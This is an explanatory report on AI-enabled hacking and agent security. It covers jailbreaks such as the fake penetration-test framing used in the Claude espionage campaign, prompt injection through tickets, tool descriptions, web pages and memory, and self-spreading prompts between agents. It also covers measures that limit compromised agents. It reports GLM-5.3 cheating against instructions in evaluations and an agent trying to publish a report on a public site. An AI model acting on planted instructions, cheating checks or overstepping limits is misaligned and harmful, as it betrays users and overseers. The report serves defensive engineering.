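Outside testers have found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with dangerous uses, and the model refused none of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described the model's safeguards as mixed, because they allowed it to help develop attacks but potentially made it harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. These results are compatible because attackers only need a jailbreak for requests the model would otherwise refuse.

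Safeguards on closed models do not fully prevent attackers from using them. In September 2026, hackers broke into OpenAI with help from Claude, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Much of what a hacker needs, such as an explanation of an error message, is help that no provider would want to refuse.

### An espionage campaign with little human labour

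Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of misuse in hacking. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the coding tool Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the targets included government agencies, technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and that the attackers got into a small number of them.

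PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* explains that the attackers jailbroke Claude by convincing it that it was carrying out a legitimate penetration test, in which a system's owner hires people to try to break into it. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for weak points, wrote attack code, stole login details and summarised what it had found. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Human operators stepped in occasionally, often with a remark as short as "Yes, continue."

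People may have contributed more than the tenth that the percentage implies, since choosing the targets and inventing the cover story may take little time but a lot of skill. Claude also made mistakes that someone had to catch, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic is the main source for this account, and Qasim reports criticism that the company released no technical data that others could use to confirm it.

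Smith (2025) quotes Anthropic's warning that "less experienced and resourced groups" could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that warning, because the state-sponsored group behind it already had experience and resources. It shows more directly that AI can reduce the labour a strong attacker needs, so the same team can pursue more targets at once.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

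In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was working under a programme that authorises outside researchers to look for weaknesses. The agents went through software that other companies had supplied for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

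Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems, but said the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. They did reach some business contact details and basic account records, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic closed the routes and switched off the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed repairs.

Cathedral says the episode revealed a serious gap between what attackers can now do and the defences around important American technology. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to a minimum.

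The 12 hours may cover only the route that worked, not the whole search for a way in. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, though a real thief might have copied the salary records by then.

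Cathedral sells AI security tools and so benefits if the findings look dramatic, while Anthropic benefits if they look modest. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, may be a more reliable source. He reviewed the draft report for the *Washington Post*. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although every company finds this difficult. The agents got in through connections that an attack-surface map covering only Anthropic's own software would have omitted.

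### How soon a capability reaches everyone

A closed model's safeguards protect the public until a comparable open-weight model exists. Several organisations have tried to measure that period. AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit a technically trained novice, and the hardest need a specialist with over ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to carry it out.

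Lee and Barry used an index of cyber ability to make a separate estimate for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). AISI then tested a newer open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three new ranges with stronger defences, and published the results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Gap |
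|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

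CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 as equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. Although the estimates use different tests, they all place open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI's latest results suggest that the gap has broadly held since July, while the abilities available to everyone have risen along with those of the closed models.

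An open-weight model that matches a closed model on a range may still fail to break into a defended company, because the ranges in AISI's July tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps in the company network and then stalled, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of the new ranges. However, a determined attacker might tune the open-weight models, which AISI did not do for the July tests. AISI estimated the cost of a full-length run with GLM-5.2 at $46, so a failed attempt costs little.

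Test scores can also mislead when a model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks, but violate instructions in separate evaluations. Correct answers obtained by breaking instructions may exaggerate the model's skill at the intended task, although a shortcut that works is as useful to a criminal as the intended method.

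### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders can use the same models. Through Project Glasswing, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody has confirmed it, written a fix and delivered the fix to users. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce the possible flaws its own models find, judge their severity and report the real ones to the software's maintainers. These steps depend on people, whose number does not grow with the number of AI-generated reports.

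Publishing a security fix can also help attackers, because the fix reveals where the flaw is. Mozilla publishes code changes to its Firefox browser before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six recent releases, and the model produced working attacks for about $1,000 of computing each. A user who merely loaded the attacker's web page could lose files, passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

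The danger depends on a race that starts when the fix becomes public:

days exposed = days until the user installs the fix − days until an attacker has a working attack,

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose a browser updates within 10 days, and AI cuts the time to build an attack from 21 days to 2. The user goes from no exposure to 8 days of it. A factory controller that engineers update once a year may already be exposed for 344 days, and the same change raises this only to 363. The browser's maker can respond by shipping fixes sooner. The factory's owner has a harder problem, because stopping production for every update may be impractical, and cheaper attacks make it more likely that somebody will use those 363 days.

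In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was lowering the barriers for attackers and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use (Uren, 2026). A wave of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes overstretched emergency response teams but sees this as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs. That may be right, but a rising count of disclosed flaws measures discovery, and the benefit depends on how many repairs users install.

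Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, doubts that new flaws matter much to ordinary criminals. Opportunistic attackers do well enough with years-old flaws that remain unpatched, and as of September Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of previously unknown ones. By this reasoning, criminals will adopt AI when it makes the whole attack easier, whether or not it finds new flaws. The argument predates Black October, but it is still a good reason for owners of neglected equipment to install old fixes before worrying about new flaws.

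Whether attackers or defenders gain more therefore depends on the system. Where software has attentive maintainers and automatic updates, its flaws can be fixed faster than before. Equipment that nobody updates gets no such benefit and becomes easier to attack.

### What happens to a fixed attacker tier

Suppose a waterworks orders pump controls that meet level 2 of IEC 62443, which requires them to withstand attackers with "generic skills". This requirement becomes harder to meet as AI lets those attackers do work that once needed a specialist.

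The evidence for this shift is stronger for tasks than for people, because the espionage group, Cathedral and Epoch AI's researchers all had expertise. None of these cases shows what a novice can achieve alone. But a skilled person can package a working set-up for others to use, as sellers of attack kits already do, and running the model costs little.

A designer can make the requirement last longer by naming the tools as well as the attacker, for example "a person with generic skills, using any AI model available on the day of the test". The lag between closed and open models also gives some warning. If the best closed model can break into a copy of the pump controls today, the waterworks should expect people to have an unguarded model with similar abilities in about half a year. That is long enough to change a password policy but not to replace the pumps, so the owner of equipment that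 lasts 20 years also needs a date for reviewing the requirement and a budget for acting on the review.

AI reduces the expertise and time an attack needs, which account for much of an attack-potential score, but it does not give an attacker physical access to a locked building or to a chip at the factory. Designers should therefore state their assumptions about skill, time and access separately. Those who have relied on a protocol being obscure have the most to reconsider, because an attacker can use a model to interpret the manual.

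## Agents with tools, permissions and memory

A chatbot that follows a planted instruction produces a bad answer, which a person may notice and ignore, but an agent may send an email, change a file or move money before anyone has read its answer. The harm therefore depends on the agent's permissions as well as on what it has read.

Suppose the company running the support desk turns its assistant into an agent that can look up and update orders, issue refunds and send emails. The agent also keeps notes on customers for later conversations.

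### How a misread input becomes an action

An agent works in a loop, and an attacker can influence every step of it. The agent reads its task and any related material, plans what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and stores anything it may need later. It repeats this until it has finished.

| Step | At the support desk | What an attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent reads a ticket asking for a refund | The ticket, its attachments and any web page it links to |
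| Plan | The model chooses to check the order first | The plan, through anything the model has read so far |
| Call a tool | The software runs the query that the model wrote | The values in the query, such as an order number |
| Read the result | The database returns the order and its delivery notes | Any field that outsiders can edit |
| Store | The agent notes that the customer prefers refunds to replacements | The note, which the agent will read again in later conversations |

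*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, describes how an attack travels round an agent's loop of reasoning, acting and reading the results. Malicious text changes the model's reasoning, and the model then calls a tool or alters its memory. The tool changes something outside the agent, which the agent later reads as a fact. For example, a ticket might trick a customer support agent into marking an order as returned. On its next round, the agent sees that the order is marked as returned and issues a refund in line with company policy, so an auditor who examined only the refund would find nothing wrong.

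Tool calls also expose ordinary programming mistakes. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 software frameworks, and each flaw could let an attacker run code. A tool that opens any file it is given may cause no trouble while a programmer chooses the files, but once a model chooses them, anyone who can influence the model can try to exploit the tool. The survey therefore treats the model as an "untrusted code generator", whose output other software must check before running it.

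Dehghantanha also proposes a measure of how close an attacker is to a harmful action:

privilege-escalation distance = the fewest steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action.

At the support desk, a ticket reaches the model and the model calls the refund tool, so the distance is 2. If a worker had to approve every refund, that route would take 3 steps. The overall distance would still be 2 if the model could email customers' data without approval, because the measure uses the shortest route. The measure also ignores how hard each step is, so a worker who approves everything would add a step without adding any protection.

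### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. The standard example is a compiler that has permission to write to its owner's billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The operating system allows this because it checks the compiler's permissions rather than the user's.

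The support agent can become a confused deputy in the same way. When someone writes a ticket that tricks the agent into issuing a refund, the refund service checks whether the agent is allowed to issue refunds, which it is. The service doesn't receive the ticket, so it can't distinguish a manager's request from one made by the person who wants the money.

A programmer can repair the compiler by making it use the user's permissions whenever it writes the user's files. Limiting the support desk's queries to the customer who filed the ticket is the same kind of repair. This repair does not protect someone whose personal agent reads a stranger's email, because the agent already has its owner's permission to read the whole mailbox and send messages from it, and the stranger needs nothing more. To protect its owner, the agent would have to track whose words led to each action, which is difficult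 because a model processes everyone's words together.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviewed a series of published attacks on AI products and found that every one began by exposing a language model to untrusted content. One of the products, Google's coding agent Jules, could follow instructions written in invisible characters, so a developer might ask it to work on a bug report that looked harmless but contained hidden commands.

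Willison, a software developer, also named the "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. As with the theft of an address from the support desk, removing any one condition stops the attack.

An email tool gives an agent an obvious way to leak data, but other ways are easy to overlook. An agent that can only open web pages can leak a customer's address by including it in the URL it requests, and the site's owner can then read it in the server logs. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes another route, in which a malicious tool gets the agent to record sensitive data with a logging tool that passes it to the attacker.

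Checking tools one at a time will miss harmful combinations. In Acharya and Gupta's example, one tool reads files and another sends email. Neither is malicious, but together they can send out a private file. An agent with n tools has n × (n − 1) ways to use one tool and then a different one, or 20 for five tools and 380 for twenty. A user who adds one tool to a safe agent may unknowingly create a harmful combination.

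Willison's test is about data theft, and an agent that passes it can still do damage. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find and set up a popular project. An attacker has added a line to the project's instructions that tells AI systems to download and run a program. The attack needs only untrusted content and permission to run commands, not private data or a way to send it out. The support agent could likewise pay false refunds without leaking anything.

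### Attackers and entry points

Dehghantanha sorts attackers into five classes:

- An external attacker has no special access and deals with the agent as any user would, for example by filing a ticket.
- A malicious content provider controls something the agent may read, such as a web page, and may never use the agent.
- A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component, such as an add-on, before the company installs it.
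- An insider or developer can change the agent's instructions, passwords or documents, deliberately or by mistake.
- A compromised service is one the agent relies on, such as an email provider, that an attacker has taken over.

These classes describe an adversary's access, which the Defense Science Board's capability tiers largely leave out. An engineer needs to consider both access and capability, since the owner of a malicious web page could be an amateur or a state. Some engineers also treat the agent itself as a possible insider. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider, who might make mistakes or be compromised.

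Dehghantanha marks ten numbered attack surfaces on a diagram of a typical agent, and groups the attacks on them into eight kinds.

| Entry point | What the attacker typically needs | Where the effect can last |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and content | A way to send input, or content the agent can read | The current session |
| Indexing of reference documents | A way to change the document collection | The index |
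| Retrieval of reference documents | Unvetted sources or weak access rules | Nowhere listed |
| Tools | A tool with weak checks on its inputs | The agent's working files |
| Cloud services | Access tokens with overly broad permissions | The token |
| Memory | Memory that the attacker can get the agent to write to | The memory |
| Other agents | An open message channel or weak identity checks | The network of agents |
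| Supply chain | The company's trust in a component | The update channel |

The last column matters most after an attack. Closing the conversation may end an ordinary prompt injection, but it doesn't repair a poisoned index or revoke a stolen token.

### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, has become the usual way to connect agents to tools. Each tool provider runs a server. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools, giving each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The agent's software puts this list into the prompt, and the model uses it to choose a tool.

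Acharya and Gupta report that there were more than 10,000 active servers and 177,000 registered tools by early 2026. They cite a study which found that the share of tools able to change something outside the agent, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tricking an agent into calling a tool has therefore become more dangerous, even if no easier.

A tool's description serves as documentation for human programmers, but it can also contain instructions to the model, and users often never see it. The security company Invariant Labs showed that the description of a "Fact of the Day" tool could make an agent send out a user's entire WhatsApp history. Such an attack does not require anyone to use the tool, because the description enters the prompt when the agent lists its tools.

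In one test that Acharya and Gupta cite, poisoned tool descriptions worked 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. They attribute this to the model's skill at following instructions. The model dates from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

Acharya and Gupta list 23 kinds of attack on MCP systems. A malicious server can offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one and receive requests meant for the trusted tool. A provider can also wait until a user has approved a tool and then change what it does. Pinning an older version, which protected some LiteLLM customers, is less useful for a tool that runs on the provider's server. The customer can save a copy of the tool's description and watch for changes, but the provider can alter the code without changing the description. None of the three MCP security benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compare fully covers changes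 made after approval, so a good score on them is not evidence of protection against such changes.

### Long-term memory

A language model does not retain earlier conversations by itself, so an agent with long-term memory saves notes in a file or database, and its software adds the relevant ones to later prompts.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads hidden text recommending a firm called ABC Travel Support for urgent travel changes. It saves the recommendation as a fact about how the user's organisation handles travel. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant advises contacting ABC Travel Support.

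The assistant's saved note is more dangerous than the hidden text it came from because the note may not show its source. When the assistant first read the hidden text, its software could at least mark the text as outside content. A month later, the claim in the note looks like something the assistant learned about its user.

Memory also gives an attack repeated chances to work. Suppose a planted note has a 2% chance of causing a harmful action each time the agent reads it. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harmful action in 50 readings is

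1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

An attack success rate that looks acceptable for a single conversation can be too high for text that the agent reads every day, because each reading gives the attack another chance to succeed. These chances are not independent, since a note about travel matters only when the user is travelling.

An attacker may need only one email to plant such a note. CybersecAsia describes research from July 2026 in which an email made a personal agent store a false fact, hide the change from the user and rely on that fact later. Hiding the change matters because a user who saw "I have updated your preferences" might ask why.

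Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial reasons. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 attempts, by 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft calls the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The count doesn't measure how many assistants changed their recommendations.

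If an agent records the source and date of every note in its memory, an injection can be traced even when the harm comes weeks later. AlgeriaTech considers it nearly impossible to trace the culprit because of that possible delay, which is too pessimistic for an agent that keeps such records. False notes are also easier to remove than a backdoor in a model's weights, since an engineer can read the notes and delete the false ones. Replacing the model would not remove them, because they are stored outside it.

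### Messages between agents

Companies often divide a task among several agents. The support desk might use one agent to read and summarise tickets and another to issue refunds. Keeping tickets away from the refund agent doesn't create a reliable trust boundary if the summary is free text, because the reading agent may copy an attacker's instruction into it. The refund agent may then give the instruction more weight than it would have given the ticket, because the summary came from inside the system.

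The way a company arranges its agents affects how far an attack can spread. Baek and colleagues describe several common arrangements. Where one agent hands out work to others, an attacker who controls it can misdirect them all. In a pipeline, each agent inherits the previous one's errors. Where equal agents debate and vote, a malicious minority can sway the result. Some systems add and remove agents as they work, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who authorised an action. An attack can also spread through shared memory, because one agent can save a false note that affects agents that had no contact with the attacker.

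Malicious text can also copy itself from one agent to the next. *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL demonstrated this with text that spreads through editable files of standing instructions.

Whether such text dies out or keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each affected agent passes it to:

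new agents affected = agents contacted × chance that each one adopts the text.

If every agent contacts 20 others and 10% of them adopt the text, each affected agent affects two more, and the number doubles every round until few unaffected agents are left. If only 4% adopt it, each affected agent affects 0.8 others on average and the outbreak fades. A modest improvement in resistance can therefore prevent a large outbreak, although the first few agents would still be affected. An attacker could respond by targeting the agents with the most contacts.

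There is less evidence on these attacks than on attacks against single agents. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that tested attacks and published materials such as code or data, and most of the tests used one agent. They caution that this describes only the studies they selected, and that others may have done the missing research.

### The demonstrations of July 2026

In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attacks ranged from hijacking Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, to poisoning an agent's memory, and that they shared one underlying flaw.

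The security company Manifold Security discovered an attack on the browser extension Claude for Chrome (The Hacker News, 2026). The extension offers nine ready-made tasks, including reading the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. It starts a task when the user clicks a button on Claude's website, but it did not check that a person had made the click, so another extension with access to that website could fake one. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently, and Manifold raised its severity rating from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10 for this case. To steal the mail, an attacker would also need a way to collect what Claude had read.

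Manifold reported the problem to Anthropic in May. Anthropic replied that it was already tracking the underlying weakness from an earlier report, but the flaw was still in the version available in mid-July. The attack worked with any of three Claude models because the mistake was in the extension, so a model that resisted injection better would not have helped. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by an agent's developers and those who offer it to users.

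Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's review of July's research, identifies the common entry point as "content the agent read, not code the attacker ran". This fits another case in the review, in which tiny hidden text on a web page made Amazon's coding agent Kiro change its own list of tool servers and start one that belonged to the attacker. It does not fit the Claude for Chrome case, where the attacker did run code, in the other extension, and Claude read only a task that Anthropic had written.

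Both cases are better described as confused deputy problems, because each agent used its owner's authority without establishing that the owner had made the request. LayerX, the company behind the earlier report on Claude for Chrome, also called that flaw a confused deputy. Programmers can fix the mistake in the extension with a check on the click, but Kiro's is harder to fix because no such check exists for the sentences on a web page.

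### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) give the following sequence of events, based on Binance's investigation.

| Date | What happened | Part played by AI |
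|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and installed tampered software | The engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool |
| September | A second engineer ran a malicious "assignment" from a fake job interview | None reported |
| 20 October | The hackers used an internal AI tool, through the second engineer's computer, to reach two more computers | The tool helped them spread |
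| 29 October | They used a stolen permission to deploy software that drained Binance's wallets | None reported |

Landymore's headline gives too much weight to the June infection by blaming the theft on "vibe coding", the practice of having AI write software from casual instructions. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the passwords. The hackers kept only their knowledge of who worked on the wallets, which they might also have found on a professional networking site.

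Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the victim had an internal AI tool, "not that the attacker had AI". Segal said every other step used a familiar method and "none of it required a model". Segal also called the hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

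Segal is right that the AI tool was one step in an otherwise conventional attack, though Binance might dispute the word "only". Binance considered the fake recruiters' approach more advanced than earlier ones because they had built trust with a social media account full of personal photos and videos. It also listed an advanced method of authorising transactions among the hackers' techniques. Running the interview assignment on a disposable virtual machine, as Segal recommends for any unvetted code, would have stopped the attack in September.

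The theft is weak evidence about prompt injection, because nothing in these accounts shows that the hackers planted instructions for the tool to follow. They controlled an employee's computer and may simply have used the tool as that employee could. A conventional program for managing staff computers might have worked just as well for them if it had the same access. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that it saw the tool's access as part of the problem. An engineer reviewing an internal agent should therefore ask both what a thief could do with it from any employee's computer and what text from an outsider could make it do.

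## Design measures that limit what a manipulated AI component can do

Training makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but does not rule it out, so engineers also restrict what an agent can read, change and send. They assume that some attacks will succeed, as engineers do when designing whole networks for cyber resiliency. The restrictions must block every route to a given harm while still letting the agent do its job.

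### Scoring the risk from a booking firm's assistant

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a threat model of an imaginary firm to show how engineers can choose such restrictions. A lone developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as an assistant. The agent takes instructions from the developer through the messaging app Telegram and answers customers' support emails. It can run commands, browse the web and query the live database, which the booking website and the payment software also use.

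Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets, including the database, the login keys, and the firm's customers, whom an attacker could deceive through the agent's emails. They derive nine harm scenarios and consider four threat sources: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents, including the agent's own mistakes.

In the scenario they examine most closely, a malicious customer steals other customers' data. The thief emails an attachment with hidden instructions, and the agent reads it, looks up customer records and sends them out. The thief must achieve two objectives, manipulating the agent and getting the data out. The scoring has four steps:

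1. For each route to an objective, compare the attacker's skill with the skill the route needs, and estimate how often the route would succeed against the existing protections. Together these give a low, moderate or high likelihood.
2. For each objective, keep the likeliest route, because the attacker will look for the easiest one.
3. Take the lower of the two results, because the theft needs both objectives.
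4. Combine that likelihood with the impact. When the impact is high, a high likelihood scores 9, a moderate one 6 and a low one 3.

| Protection | Manipulating the agent | Getting the data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---:|
| None | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox with no network access | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, email allow-list and cleaned output | High | Low | 3 |

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. This one stops the agent from sending data with a command, but the agent can still send data through OpenClaw's email tool, which runs outside the sandbox. The agent can also put the data into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. The developer's app automatically fetches the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server. An allow-list of approved recipients blocks the email route, and software that strips such addresses from replies blocks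 the Telegram one. Even with these measures, manipulation of the agent remains highly likely because it has to read customers' emails.

The allow-list may be weaker than the score implies, because the thief is a customer and the agent has to reply to customers. If the list includes every customer, the agent can still email the stolen records to the thief. The firm would then also have to limit which records the agent can see while it answers an email.

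Another scenario needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings too, and the payment software starts trying to refund them. Van hamme and colleagues score this scenario 6, or 3 if the agent has read-only access to the database.

Read-only access would also prevent the agent from cancelling the bookings it was supposed to cancel. As an alternative, Van hamme and colleagues mention having the database hold each change until a person confirms it. A developer who expected to cancel 30 bookings would probably notice a request to confirm 400.

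The scores are expert judgements on coarse scales, and small differences in the inputs change them. In the scoring tables, an easy attack route is still rated moderately likely even when strong controls block it. If the assessors had thought it easy for a customer to get data out, the same three controls would have left the risk of theft at 6. They rated the impact of accidental damage to the database as moderate, but the method uses the highest impact from any threat source, so the faulty cancellation scores 6 instead of 4.

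The comparison between protections is more reliable than the scores assigned to them. A diagram of the routes out of the system shows that a sandbox around one tool does not restrict the others, whatever score the sandbox receives.

### Least privilege and sandboxing

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task needs. For the support desk's agent, the database could return only the records of the customer who filed the ticket. The refund tool could accept only that customer's orders and refuse any amount above the purchase price. The email tool could send only to the address on file. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so they hold even if text in a ticket fully controls the model.

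A password or access token is not precise enough for this purpose. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there. To avoid the confused deputy problem, the refund service must also identify whose request the agent is carrying out.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) measured limits of this kind on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Attackers' instructions are hidden in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. To test security, the researchers inserted the attacker's chosen tool call directly, as if the model had already followed the hidden instructions. No attempt to steal data succeeded. The limits reduced the share of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6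 if a simulated person approved some of the blocked actions, though a real person would sometimes approve the wrong ones.

A sandbox applies the same principle to a whole program. It is most useful for coding agents, which need to run commands that nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

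Each exception to a sandbox's network restrictions could also let data leak. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent that nobody had attacked failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A sandbox that allowed access to that site, which a programmer might well want, would not have stopped the upload.

### What human approval catches

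Many agents ask a person for approval before they take a risky action. This is a strong protection only if people examine each request, and they usually don't. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests.

Most of those requests are harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

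The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people may take more care when their own files are at stake. Anthropic also ran the comparison to justify replacing most approvals with a classifier, a model that judges each command. But the decline over a session does not depend on comparing testers with real users, and it suggests that adding approval requests can make each one less useful.

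The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so text an attacker plants in them cannot reach it directly. It did worse when an agent had exceeded its instructions while trying to help. In an earlier test of 52 real cases, it missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work may not want it to delete the history.

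Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attempts in an outside test succeeded with the classifier on. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Asking people to approve a few consequential decisions is likely to work better than asking them to approve every command. Users reject 39% of the plans the coding agent shows them before it starts, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people read the plans. At the support desk, a worker might be asked to approve only refunds above a set amount, and see the order, the payment and the delivery record next to the agent's request.

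### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for when an agent needs a person's approval. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

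An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision. Meta adapted the rule from Willison's lethal trifecta but widened the third property to cover an agent that deletes files or spends money.

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages a person's email and could forward private messages to an attacker. The designer can remove any one property. The assistant might read only emails from trusted senders, work in a test account with nothing private, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless the user has checked the draft.

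The support desk's agent has all three properties, since it reads tickets, sees customers' records and pays refunds. It would be useless if it could not read tickets, and without access to records it could answer only general questions. The company could instead have the agent draft replies and refunds for a worker to send, but the worker would still have much of the job to do.

An agent can also move from one pair of properties to another. In Meta's example, it first searches the web without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. The text it read on the web may still influence it, but can't make it send anything out.

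A defense that covers only one session leaves a gap for agents with memory, because a saved note can bring untrusted text into a later session. *SPA* (2026) deals with these delayed attacks by attaching security labels to whatever an agent stores, so the restrictions on the original text still apply when the agent later uses the note.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also treats an agent that can see one customer's order the same as one that can see the whole database, though the first can leak far less.

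### Tracking where information came from

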